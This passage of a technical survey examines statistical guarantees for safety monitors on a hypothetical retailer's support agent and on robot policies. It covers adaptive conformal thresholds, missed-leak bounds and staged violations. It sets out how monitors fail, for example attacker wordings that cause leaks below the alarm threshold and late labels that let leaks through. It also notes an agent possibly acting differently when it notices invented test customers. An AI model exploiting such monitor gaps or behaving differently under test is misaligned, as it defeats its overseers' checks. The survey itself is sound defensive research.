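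The method makes no assumption about the data. If α_t falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite, no more false alarms occur and α_t rises again. If it goes above 1, every episode sets off the alarm and α_t falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which means that the errors cannot drift far from their target in total. Over T compliant episodes,

|share of false alarms − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ)

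With α_1 = 5% and γ = 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès used, the right-hand side is 191/T. The retailer needs 3,820 compliant episodes before the bound guarantees a rate within five percentage points of the target, and 19,100 for one point. Raising the step size γ to 0.05 reduces the 3,820 episodes to 400 but makes the alarm unstable. Two false alarms in a row would lower α_t from 5% to −4.5% and switch the alarm off for about the next 18 compliant episodes. The retailer could try to prevent this by keeping α_t above zero, but the guarantee would no longer apply. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses the method in safety analysis, states the bound only for updates that don't restrict α_t in this way.

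Missing labels are a more basic obstacle. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility, where the outcome is known from each day's prices. The retailer needs to know whether each episode was compliant, but if it stops an episode at the alarm, it can't observe how that episode would have ended. It would have to let episodes continue after an alarm, or judge from the prefix whether the alarm was false.

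To limit misses, the method updates only on violating episodes, so it is even slower when violations are rare. At a base rate of 2%, collecting the 3,820 outcomes would take 191,000 episodes.

### One bad week within a good average

Even with all the labels they need, these methods control only an average over time. An average miss rate of 5% allows 50 misses in 1,000 violating episodes, and all 50 could fall in one week without breaking the guarantee.

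Suppose an attacker finds a wording that makes the agent leak records at scores lower than any in the calibration set. The retailer uses the adaptive rule to limit misses, with α = 5% and γ = 0.005, and learns of every leak immediately. Each miss lowers α_t by 0.00475, so α_t falls from 5% to below zero after 11 leaks, and the alarm then sounds in every episode. Those 11 leaks are 1.1% of 1,000 violating episodes, well below the 5% limit. If the retailer learns of leaks a week late, all of that week's leaks get through before the threshold moves.

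*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) provides bounds for shorter periods. The 2021 paper had a similar result, but it required a known amount of shift, a particular model of how the data arise and a predictor that is never refitted. The later paper describes all three conditions as unrealistic, and its bounds instead require smooth score distributions. They still depend on seeing the outcomes, so they cannot protect the first few episodes of an attack.

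*Conformal decision theory* moves from predictions to the decisions themselves. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust a number λ that controls how boldly a system acts:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t)

Here ℓ_t is the loss from the latest decision, between 0 and 1, ε is the target for the average loss, and η is a step size. The system must be *eventually safe*: there must be a value λ_safe such that staying at or below it for K steps brings the average loss down to the target or lower. The average loss over t steps is then at most

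ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K) / t

The retailer could use the alarm threshold as λ and count a leak as a loss of 1. A threshold of zero stops every episode immediately and prevents every leak, so λ_safe = 0 and K = 1. Unlike the adaptive rule for false alarms, this rule doesn't require guessing how a stopped episode would have ended, because an episode stopped before the email is sent leaks nothing. But an undiscovered leak counts as a loss of zero and raises the threshold, so missing labels gradually disable the alarm.

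With a starting threshold of 0.6, η = 0.05 and a target of 0.5%, the bound allows 5 + 13 = 18 leaks in the first 1,000 episodes. At a base rate of 2%, an agent with no monitor would cause about 20 leaks.

A system can meet its average safety target and still cause harm, as an experiment by Lekeufack and colleagues shows. A simulated robot had to cross a crowd of pedestrians, whose movements came from a video, while keeping an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. At the smallest of four step sizes, the average distance was 3.3 metres, but the robot collided with someone. It had no collisions at the three larger step sizes, which let it react faster. A second planner, based on adaptive conformal inference, collided at every step size tried. The experiment used only one scene, so it does not measure how often either planner fails.

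### When the agent's own policy causes the shift

Replacing the agent's model is a shift that the retailer itself controls. It may not know how customers will respond, but it may be able to compute how likely each model is to take a given action. *Conformal policy control*, from Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, uses this knowledge to limit how far a new model may depart from an old one. If π₀ is the old policy (again meaning what chooses the agent's actions), π the new one and β a cap on the ratio between them, the combined policy is

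π_β(action | context) ∝ min(π(action | context), β × π₀(action | context))

Suppose that at step 5 the old model pastes the customer's whole record with probability 2% and otherwise sends only the order number, while the new model pastes the record with probability 10%. With β = 2, the cap on pasting is twice the old model's probability, or 4%, and after rescaling the combined agent pastes the record 4.3% of the time. Increasing β moves the combined agent from nearly matching the old model to nearly matching the new one.

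To choose β, the method reweights the old model's labelled outcomes by the ratio of the two policies and estimates the risk at each β. It increases β from the smallest value and stops before the estimated risk, including an allowance for the worst possible new outcome, exceeds α. The expected loss in deployment is then at most α plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one calibration case were different.

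All the labels can come from the old model, so the retailer can set β before it launches the new one. The cap also ensures overlap, since it assigns probability zero to any action that the old model never took. An agent under this cap could therefore never use a tool that the old model didn't have.

The method needs an old model whose risk is already at or below α. It also needs action probabilities, which a retailer renting its model may be unable to obtain. The mix of requests must stay the same, so the guarantee does not cover attackers who change their behaviour. The exact weights take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them, although their theorem assumes exact weights.

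In one test, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial problem that resembles protein design. The share of proposals that broke the constraints rose above 80% without the cap but stayed under control with it. A support agent's episode is a harder case, because the ratios multiply from step to step. If the new model is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each action, the ratio for the whole episode is about 11 after six steps and over 3,000 after 20. A few old episodes would then dominate the risk estimate, and the method would probably have to keep the new model very close to the old one.

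### Detecting that exchangeability has failed

The retailer can at least test whether its old episodes are still a guide to new ones. It can use a test martingale, the gambler's wealth from the section on theorems, to bet against exchangeability. The retailer ranks each new compliant episode's maximum among the maxima of all compliant episodes so far. If the episodes are exchangeable and no maxima tie, every rank is equally likely, regardless of the earlier ranks.

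Suppose the gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that new maxima will be unusually high. The wealth triples when a new maximum falls in the top tenth and shrinks to 7/9 of its value otherwise. Under exchangeability, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If a model update puts 30% of new maxima in the top tenth, the wealth typically grows from 1 to 20 in about 20 compliant episodes.

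The delay is longer if the gambler lost money before the update. After 100 typical episodes without a shift, the wealth is about 0.00001, and reaching a wealth of 20 would then take about 95 episodes after the update instead of 20 episodes. Restarting the bet regularly shortens the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false detection.

Late labels are less of a problem here, because the retailer can rank all episodes instead of only the compliant ones. It then couldn't tell a change in compliant episodes from a rise in the base rate, but it would want to know about either. Rare violations remain hard to monitor, because a new kind of attack could go on for a long time before there were enough violating episodes for a test to detect it. A test may also find nothing because the bets were on the wrong kind of change. The gambler above would lose money if the new model's scores fell,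 even though lower scores could mean that the monitor now misses more leaks.

Prinster and colleagues recommend such tests for detecting changes in the contexts an agent encounters. But Barber and colleagues observe that work on these tests covers detecting a failure of exchangeability and doesn't provide guarantees for predictions made after it. By the time a test detects a shift, the agent has already run episodes under a threshold that may no longer be valid. The retailer then has to recalibrate on new compliant episodes, and until it has enough of them, its alarm has no guaranteed false alarm rate.

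## Robot experiments that limit missed failures

When a robot's monitor misses a failure, the robot may crash or break something, whereas a false alarm usually only makes it stop. Several robotics groups have therefore calibrated alarms on failed runs, just as the retailer calibrated on violating episodes to guarantee a timely warning.

### Warnings for drivers and grippers

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced the approach to robotics. Its warning system uses a model that predicts what will happen next and a score for how dangerous the prediction looks. The method sets the warning threshold from the ranked scores of about 1/ε past unsafe situations, so that at most a fraction ε of new ones occur without a warning.

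They prove that with only T unsafe examples, any rule based on the ranking must raise a false alarm in at least a share 1 − (1 + T)ε of safe situations. For nine examples and a 5% limit, that share is 50%, because the rule can meet the limit only by sounding the alarm at random in half of all cases. They recommend about 29 examples for a 5% limit, somewhat more than the minimum.

Luo and colleagues compare this with a high-confidence guarantee, which by Hoeffding's inequality would take about 600 unsafe examples for a 5% limit at 95% confidence. The comparison overstates how many examples high confidence requires, since the binomial rule described earlier needs only 59.

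They first tested a system that warns drivers when another road user is about to come too close. They used 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration, the average miss rate over 100 random splits was within one or two percentage points of the target, and the false alarm rate was well below 1%. The second test used a simulated gripper picking up objects. A 5% target gave a 5% miss rate and an 11% false alarm rate, while a 10% target gave a 10% miss rate and a 4% false alarm rate. When the researchers replaced the gripper's score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%.

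The researchers split the data at random in both tests. This guarantees exchangeability, so the results do not show whether a threshold set in Boston would work in Singapore.

The miss rate also varied between splits. On another set of driving data, its variance at a 6% target was 0.0014, which is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the target. Some of this variation comes from the small number of test cases, and Luo and colleagues consider the variance very low. They suggest that an average guarantee may satisfy an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. The same concern applies to a retailer with thousands of cases.

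### An average that many alarms exceed

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, examined this variation in a toy problem in which a run fails if the sum of an observed number and a hidden one exceeds a threshold. They calibrated conformal predictors on many different training sets, with a 5% limit on misses. The average miss rate stayed within the limit, but many individual predictors had miss rates above it.

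The robot experiments do not count how many calibration sets lead to a true miss rate above the limit, but theory gives a rough figure. If each set contains 50 independent failures and the limit is 5%, the true miss rate exceeds 5% for 28% of sets. Only a high-confidence guarantee limits how often this happens.

Farid and colleagues obtain one from PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". They start with a probability distribution over neural networks, the *prior*, and training turns it into another distribution, from which they draw the network that watches a run. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets,

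expected error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N))

where N is the number of training environments and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the prior. Even if training changes nothing, so that KL is zero, the added term at 95% confidence is 24 percentage points for 50 environments and 2 points for 10,000.

The experiments therefore used a lot of data. For a drone avoiding obstacles, the researchers trained the prior on 10,000 simulated environments and computed the bound on another 10,000. For a robot arm picking up mugs, they used 5,000 for each step. Each error rate in the table is the share of all runs that were either misses or false alarms.

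| Task | Runs that fail | Guaranteed limit on errors | Errors in simulation | Errors on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, medium-quality policy | 22% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |

The limits were close to the simulated error rates, but there were too few hardware trials to test the limits. All three errors with the real drone were false alarms.

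A limit on total errors can still allow many missed failures. In the toy problem, when 87.5% of runs succeed, the predictor with the fewest errors never raises an alarm, so it misses every failure but is wrong in only 12.5% of runs. Farid and colleagues therefore also derive separate bounds on the rates of missed failures and false alarms. These bounds depend on how many examples there are of the rarer outcome. They warn that a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time may need a very large number of runs, since 10,000 runs would contain only about ten failures.

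Much of this data goes into training a network and certifying it on the same runs. If the retailer's monitor is already trained, only its threshold needs a guarantee, which the binomial rule provides with far fewer episodes.

### Learning from a person who stops the flight

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, a person defines failure by watching simulated quadcopter flights and stopping any that become unsafe. The state at that moment, such as the quadcopter's position, tilt and velocity, joins a collection of unsafe states. During a new flight, the alarm compares the current state with this collection and with states from flights that nobody stopped:

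score = squared distance to the nearest unsafe state − squared distance to the nearest safe state

A low score means danger. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers score each unsafe state against the other unsafe states and choose a cut-off by rank. Using the same states to define and calibrate the score would normally invalidate the limit on missed failures. Strictly, the rank argument requires adding the new state to the collection before scoring the old ones. The researchers prove that skipping this step can only raise the old scores, which makes the alarm more sensitive and preserves the limit. With 25 unsafe states, they can limit the miss rate to as little as 1/26, or about 4%. Reserving ten of those states for calibration would have raised the lowest possible limit to about 9%.

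The alarm checks every state in a flight, but the repeated checks do not raise the miss rate. A flight ends at its first unsafe state. If no alarm sounds during an unsafe flight, then none sounds at its last state, so

P(no alarm during the flight | unsafe) ≤ P(no alarm at the last state | unsafe) ≤ ε

The earlier checks can only add alarms. Some of these will be false, and the theorem sets no limit on them.

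The proof relies on the alarm at the final moment, so it guarantees a warning but no lead time, unlike the wrapper by Katz and colleagues. Any lead time has to come from the labels. The person can stop a flight before a crash, or the researchers can mark a state several steps earlier as the unsafe one. If the retailer marked the step at which its agent sends the email, an alarm at that step would satisfy the theorem but come too late.

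In one test, the quadcopter's controller did not know about four obstacles and crashed in 52% of flights. The researchers calibrated on 25 crashes, tested on 500 flights and repeated the experiment 20 times. When the limit was set between 4% and 96%, the average share of flights that crashed without warning stayed within it. The study shows false alarms only as curves. The combined score produced fewer false alarms than distance to unsafe states or safe states alone, and about as many as a random forest, a standard classifier.

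Another test used camera images from 200 simulated flights through a gate. One of the researchers had stopped 45 of the flights. Each of 20 splits used 30 of these unsafe flights for calibration and the other 15 for testing. The average miss rate was below the target for every image compression method, though false alarms varied.

The researchers also had the controller switch to a backup plan whenever its planned path set off the alarm. In simulation, this reduced collisions from 52% to 14%. Forbidding the controller to enter the alarm region reduced them only to 32%, because the crashes moved to places outside it. For a real quadcopter, one researcher stopped 52 of 100 simulated flights. The team chose a miss limit of 9.6% so that about 5% of all flights would become unsafe without warning. In 30 real flights, the quadcopter avoided some of the behaviour the researcher had flagged, such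 as flying through a ladder, but the study gives no miss rate for these flights.

### A quarter of a second's notice

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, build the lead time into the calibration. They simulate a manoeuvre in which a test pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other way. The aircraft's exact properties are unknown, and the flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half the acceleration of gravity. The pilot needs the warning at least 0.25 seconds before the flight becomes unsafe.

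The researchers therefore calibrated the alarm on the moment 0.25 seconds before each violation. A linear model predicted the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead, and the alarm scored this prediction by its distance to unsafe and safe examples. They used 50 unsafe flights for calibration and 500 flights for testing, and repeated this with ten datasets. They counted any warning less than 0.25 seconds before a violation as a miss, and the average miss rate stayed below the target at every level tested.

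This study also reports false alarms only as curves. The monitor raised fewer false alarms than three of the four alternatives, but it did not beat the fourth, a simple check of whether the predicted acceleration was near the limit. When a rule is explicit, predicting the next state and applying the rule to it may work as well as a learned measure of danger. The retailer could predict its agent's next action and run its mechanical checker on the prediction.

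Feldman and colleagues calibrate on the risk at one moment, which can never exceed the retailer's early maximum. With separate calibration episodes, calibrating on the early maximum therefore gives the same guarantee with an equal or higher threshold, so it causes no more false alarms than their method does.

### Spilled rice and needless stops

A monitor can also check each action before the robot carries it out. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this to a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle, which may be empty or filled with rice. A *world model*, a neural network that predicts the results of planned actions, estimates the probability that the next movements will cause a spill. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the robot stops.

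The researchers recorded 50 spills and set the threshold so that the robot would accept at most 12% of spill-causing movements. They compared a world model that used only a camera with one that also used a touch sensor, testing each in 50 trials with a filled bottle and 50 with an empty one.

| Sensors | Threshold | Spills with a filled bottle | Needless stops with an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
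| Camera | 0.02 | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 40% |

A rate of 14% in 50 trials is compatible with a limit of 12%, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 27%. The difference in needless stops is too large to be due to chance. The camera could not show whether the bottle contained rice, and the camera-only model gave more than half of the spill-causing movements a probability below 0.2. Calibration corrected for this by lowering the threshold until the robot also stopped for most tilts of an empty bottle.

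Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many safe actions a monitor must refuse because its model represents them as similar to hazardous ones. They group logged actions into cells by how similarly the model represents the situations and actions. A monitor that makes one decision per cell can stop every logged hazard only by also refusing every safe action in the same cells. The share of safe actions in those cells, which they call the *overlap*, is therefore the minimum it must refuse. In a visual navigation task, they compared three ways of using safety labels in training. At the same conformal limit, a separate network trained only on those labels had the lowest overlap and refused the fewest safe actions.

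The same problem would arise if the retailer's monitor could see which tools the agent used but not what it wrote. In the earlier example with 80 supplier requests, the monitor could stop all 20 leaks only by also stopping the 60 harmless emails. A monitor that read each email before the tool sent it could avoid those false alarms.

### Collecting failures on purpose

The researchers could collect failures because they chose conditions in which failures were frequent or harmless. Farid and colleagues hid obstacles behind other obstacles, Feldman and colleagues simulated aircraft until 50 had broken the limit, and Kim and colleagues trained their robot to spill. A support agent that violates policy in 2% of episodes would need about 2,950 episodes to produce the 59 violations required to limit missed violations to 5% with 95% confidence.

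The retailer can collect violations at a higher rate than they occur in practice. Luo and colleagues point out that the threshold depends only on unsafe examples, so adding or removing safe ones does not affect the limit on misses. But the collected failures must resemble those in deployment. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* tested this by calibrating only on flights that started in one half of a room. The miss rate rose well above the 5% target as more test flights started in the other half. When a quarter of the calibration flights started there, the miss rate stayed near the target whatever the mix of test flights.

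The retailer could stage leaks safely by running its agent on a copy of its system with invented customers, a supplier mailbox it controls and an email tool that records messages without sending them. It would write requests like those from real suppliers and keep the episodes in which the agent pasted the whole record into its reply. If a quarter of the requests led to a leak, as in the example, collecting 59 violations would take about 236 episodes. The retailer could stage unauthorised refunds, unconfirmed booking changes and deleted files in the same way, because it can reset the copy after each episode.

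Telling the agent to leak the data would be faster, but the instruction might make its behaviour more obviously suspicious. The threshold would then be too high to catch many unprompted leaks. The rice experiment has a similar limitation. Kim and colleagues used the robot trained to spill for both calibration and testing, and did not measure how well the threshold catches accidental spills.

Some violations are hard to stage even in a realistic copy. The retailer cannot know what wording an attacker will try next, and its agent may act differently if it notices that the customers are invented. The retailer would have to add real violations to the calibration set as it found them. Until then, its limit on missed violations would cover only the kinds it had staged.

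## Robot experiments that limit false alarms

A robotics group may have few or no recorded failures on which to calibrate an alarm, so most groups that work on learned policies calibrate on successful runs only. Their robots imitate human demonstrations, using a neural network that takes in camera images and produces the next few movements. The researchers record successful runs anyway when they check that the robot works, and they can use the rank argument to set a limit on false alarms from those runs. The detection rate then depends entirely on the score.

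### Scores that need no failures

Such a robot usually plans several movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, used this overlap to detect failures by adding up how much each new plan differs from the previous one. The alarm sounds when the total passes the 95th percentile of the totals from 50 successful simulated runs or ten real ones. In a simulated task where two robots had to close a box, this monitor caught 99% of failures. Its false alarm rate was 6% with familiar boxes and 7% with boxes of other sizes, close to the 5% target.

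Disagreement only reveals a robot that keeps changing its plans. In tests where the robot mostly failed by confidently doing the wrong thing, disagreement detected 44% of failures. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model, which watched the video and judged whether the robot was making progress. Counting an alarm from either source raised the detection rate to 93% and increased the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. On a real robot that pushed a chair, the combination caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. Agia and colleagues say their monitor detects failures as they occur and does not predict them.

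A running total also tends to pass its threshold late, because the threshold comes from the totals of complete runs. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reproduced the plan-comparison score on a simulated task in which a robot places a square nut on a peg. Successful runs took 151 steps on average, but the average alarm came at step 352. When they replaced the constant threshold with a functional conformal band, which follows the normal course of the scores, the average alarm came at step 119.

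Xu and colleagues also proposed a faster score. They train a network to turn observations from successful runs into standard random noise. The network turns unfamiliar observations into unusually large values, and the score is the sum of their squares. Computing it takes about 0.04 seconds per step, whereas comparing plans takes 1.45 seconds because the robot has to generate 256 of them. They also tested random network distillation, in which one network has fixed random weights and a second learns to reproduce its outputs on successful runs. The score is the second network's error, which is larger on unfamiliar data.

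A robot may cope well with an unfamiliar scene, such as one with a block of a new size. Römer and colleagues therefore raise an alarm only when the robot's observations are unusual and its planned actions are also uncertain. They use random network distillation to detect unusual observations. To measure uncertainty about actions, they generate between 30 and 256 plans at each step, divide the space around the robot's hand into small cells and measure how widely the planned positions scatter over the cells.

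They measure this scatter by entropy instead of variance. When a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, its plans form two tight clusters, which have high variance even though both routes are good. Entropy stays low in that case and rises only when the plans spread over many cells.

### False alarm rates above the target

Most of these studies also test the robot in changed conditions, which the guarantee does not cover, and there the false alarm rate often exceeds the target.

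Xu and colleagues set a 5% limit on false alarms in every experiment. In simulation, they had between 747 and 989 successful runs for each of four tasks with their main type of policy. They tested on 1,000 runs under normal conditions and 2,000 in which the camera moved up by ten centimetres partway through. The best score in each setting averaged 76% balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. With a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, this would mean a detection rate of 57%. That estimate is slightly optimistic because it uses the best score in each setting, chosen after the results were known.

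On real robots that folded a towel or wiped up a spill, the best balanced accuracy averaged 74%. The researchers then changed the scene, for instance by crumpling the towel beforehand and placing an unfamiliar spatula next to it. With bands calibrated on the normal scene, some monitors raised an alarm in nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues explain that the robot moved more slowly and jerkily in the changed scene. Calibrating on successful runs from the changed scene helped, but a user would have to collect such runs for every new scene.

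The real-robot calibration sets were also small. After the researchers used some runs to draw the band, between 12 and 23 remained for setting its width, and a 5% limit on false alarms needs at least 19. With 12 runs, a band as wide as the largest deviation still gives a false alarm rate of 1 in 13, or 7.7%, even when the scene does not change. Moving the target between 1% and 10% had little effect on the real robots because, with so few runs, the largest deviation set the width for most of these targets.

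Xu and colleagues rank scores partly by weighted accuracy, which favours alarms that sound too often because it weights the detection rate by the share of *successful* runs. In a task where the robot moves a can and succeeds 98% of the time, an alarm that sounded in every run would get a weighted accuracy of 98%.

Römer and colleagues averaged their results over target false alarm rates from 1% to 10%, so the average target was 5.5%. Their conformal band had a false alarm rate of 16% and a constant threshold had one of 13%, both well above the average target. The constant threshold caught 59% of failures, and its alarms came on average 45% of the way through the maximum run length.

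The paper gives two likely reasons for the excess. About 70% of the test runs took place under changed conditions. The same successful runs also served both to train the novelty score and to set its threshold, which probably made the threshold too low. The two real-robot tasks had only ten successful runs, enough for a 10% limit but not for the lower targets.

The version they prefer sets a threshold separately for each step, which has no guarantee. Its average false alarm rate of 35% hides large differences between tasks:

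| Task | Successful runs for calibration | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 50 | 75% | 43% | 32% of maximum length |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 50 | 84% | 38% | 28% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 50 | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 10 | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 10 | 100% | 7% | 27% |

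Each real task had only 20 test runs, so the 30% false alarm rate on the rope task is three false alarms in about ten successful runs. Römer and colleagues also chose the type of threshold and the number of recent steps to add up based on how well they worked on the test runs, so results on new data would probably be somewhat worse.

### Tasks the monitor has never seen

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that follow written instructions, so users can ask them to do tasks for which they have no demonstrations. A monitor that treats anything unfamiliar as a sign of failure is of little use for such policies. The monitor in *SAFE* (2025) instead uses the policy's internal features, which are the numbers in its last layer before it produces an action. A small network trained on both successful and failed runs turns these numbers into a failure score, but the conformal band is computed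 from successful runs only.

The researchers tested the monitor on four combinations of policy and simulator and on a real robot arm. They collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of the arm's 13 tasks, such as unfolding a cloth or putting a lid on a pot. In every test they held some tasks out of both training and calibration. The table shows AUROC for the simpler of their two networks.

| Policy and tasks | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
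|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, ten simulated tasks | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| π₀, the same ten tasks | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| π₀-FAST, the same ten tasks | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A reproduction of π₀, eight simulated tasks | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| π₀-FAST, 13 tasks with a real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 |

The loss is largest on the real arm. The researchers suggest this is because the real tasks are more varied, so their failures have less in common. In simulation, failing runs of the same policy often produced similar activity inside the network across tasks, because the arm moved into odd positions and out of the camera's view.

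The simulator with the ten tasks ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so the length of a run could have revealed its outcome, as with the ALFWorld agents. The researchers therefore cut all runs of a task to the length of the shortest one before computing AUROC.

On unseen tasks, the false alarm rate stayed close to the target in two of the five tests and exceeded it in the other three. None of the alternative scores kept to the target in every test either. *SAFE* attributes this to differences between the calibration tasks and the new ones.

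Their design makes such differences likely. The researchers had trained the network on other runs of the calibration tasks, so it probably gave successes on those tasks lower scores than successes on new ones. They also used the calibration runs to choose the network's settings. In the tests with ten tasks, only seven were available for calibration. If all runs of a task reach similar scores, the calibration runs count as only seven episodes, and no finite threshold can guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 in 8, or 12.5%, on a new task.

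A support agent also receives new kinds of request. If the retailer calibrates on thousands of delivery enquiries and refund requests, it still has only two kinds of request to go on when judging what a compliant episode of a third kind looks like.

### How the results change with the target

Permitting a higher false alarm rate lowers the threshold, so alarms become more frequent and come earlier. Balanced accuracy is 50% if the alarm never sounds or sounds in every run, and a useful monitor exceeds 50% at some thresholds between these extremes.

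*SAFE* varies the target and plots balanced accuracy against average alarm time on unseen tasks, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. A good curve reaches high accuracy with early alarms. The paper's monitor had the best curves in two of the four simulated tests and did about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Some of the alternatives needed ten action plans per step, and generating these made one policy take 1.5 times as long and another 2.2 times as long.

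Römer and colleagues found that as the target rose from 1% to 10%, the detection rate and the false alarm rate rose together and balanced accuracy barely changed. They conclude that no target is best in general. The choice still matters a lot for the retailer, because at a base rate of 2%, loosening the target enough to raise both rates by one percentage point causes 49 more false alarms for each additional violation caught.

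The number of steps included in the score also affects the trade-off between false alarms and detection speed. Römer and colleagues add up the scores of recent steps because a single strange image often means nothing. When they used only the current step, the alarm sounded in most successful runs. Including more steps reduced false alarms but usually slowed detection. They suggest that a surgical robot might need the earlier alarm, while fewer false alarms would be worth the delay in a warehouse, where a misplaced object does little harm and a person has to check every alarm.

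### Comparing the alarm with the start of the failure

The *SAFE* network learns from labels that mark every step of a failed run as failing, including any steps before something went wrong. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) went through simulated runs frame by frame and marked the first clear deviation, such as a missed object or a frozen arm. If the robot recovered and completed the task, they also marked the recovery.

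Because this labelling is slow, they trained their network in two stages:

1. They computed rough labels from the robot's movements. Sudden changes between consecutive plans and large movements counted as signs of failure, and the network learned to predict these signs.
2. They selected the runs on which the network was least certain, up to 15% of the runs from the seen tasks, and trained it further on exact labels for every step.

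Training and calibration used three tasks, and testing used those three and seven others. For π₀ on unseen tasks, the network ranked failing steps above normal ones with an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.766 for the monitor from *SAFE*. For whole runs, the network's AUROC was 0.818 and the *SAFE* monitor's was 0.677.

The method worked less well with OpenVLA, which produces one movement at a time and so has no overlapping plans to compare. On the seen tasks, the same type of network had an AUROC of 0.745 for steps but only 0.506 for whole runs, which is about chance. Failing steps come late in a run, so a score that only rose with time could rank steps well without distinguishing failed runs from successful ones of the same length.

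Ma and colleagues then set conformal bands for 15 targets between 2% and 90%. At the target with the highest balanced accuracy for single steps, the average alarm came before the average labelled start of the failure. This is encouraging, but many alarms could still have come late. If half came 20 steps early and half came ten steps late, the average would still be five steps early. Ma and colleagues also chose this target using the test results. They do not report how many successful runs triggered an alarm, and this cannot be inferred from single-step accuracy because false alarms accumulate over a run.

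Their labels apply to whole runs. If a robot misses an object, triggers the alarm and then picks the object up on the second attempt, the alarm was correct about the miss but counts as false because the run succeeded. The conformal limit on false alarms applies to all successful runs, including those with such recoveries.

*SAFE* also labelled when failures began, but only to evaluate its monitor. With a 15% target, the monitor had already flagged 40% of π₀-FAST's failures in the ten simulated tasks after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so these alarms probably reflect how difficult the task and starting scene looked rather than a mistake by the robot. For the retailer, the equivalent would be an alarm based on the customer's first message.

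Ma and colleagues describe two related monitors from 2026. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* uses only labels for whole runs to learn which part of a failed run contains the failure. *Foresight* is designed for long tasks and computes its score from a world model's internal states. Temporal-difference calibration, described earlier, also avoids comparing every early step directly with the final outcome.

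### Calibrating on altered scenes

If a robot will face changed scenes, researchers can calibrate on runs from changed scenes. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added distracting objects and clutter, reworded the instructions and ran the robot again. They used the new runs to train a score like the one in *SAFE* and to set the new score's band. They then tested the result under further changes, including new objects, tasks and lighting.

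The next table gives their F1 scores, averaged over targets from 10% to 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures that the alarm catches.

| Policy | Successful calibration runs (ordinary + altered) | F1 with ordinary runs only | F1 with altered runs added | F1 if the alarm always sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulated | 45 + 53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
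| OpenVLA, simulated | 42 + 23 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π₀, real robot | 14 + 9 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π₀-FAST, real robot | 19 + 12 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Adding altered runs improved F1 for all four. But with π₀ on the real robot, an alarm that sounded in every run would have had a higher F1 than either monitor. F1 penalizes constant alarms only lightly when failures are common, and judging by the last column, between 36% and 71% of the test runs failed. If 2% of runs failed, such an alarm would have an F1 of only 0.04.

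Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a larger area under the curve for all four, and the improvement was statistically significant for all except OpenVLA. These areas cover only the part of the curve that the chosen targets reach, so an alarm that always sounds gets 0 instead of 0.5. They are therefore not comparable with the AUROC figures from *SAFE*.

Changing both the scene and the wording helped more than changing either alone. For OpenVLA, the best F1 at any target was 0.922 with visual changes only and 0.959 with both. Rajaprakash and colleagues also trained a score entirely in simulation and calibrated it on altered runs with the real robot. This score worked better than one trained and calibrated on the small set of real runs.

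The method does not restore exchangeability, so the false alarm rate can still exceed the limit if the robot meets a different mixture of scenes or changes that nobody tried.

### What carries over to language model agents

The statistical method needs a score for each step and a label for each episode. A support agent can supply both, so the method transfers directly. The retailer could have the agent generate its next action several times and measure how much the versions differ, as Römer and colleagues do with robot movements. If the retailer runs its own model, it could also read the model's internal features. A retailer that rents its model may not have access to those features, and it would pay for every extra action generated.

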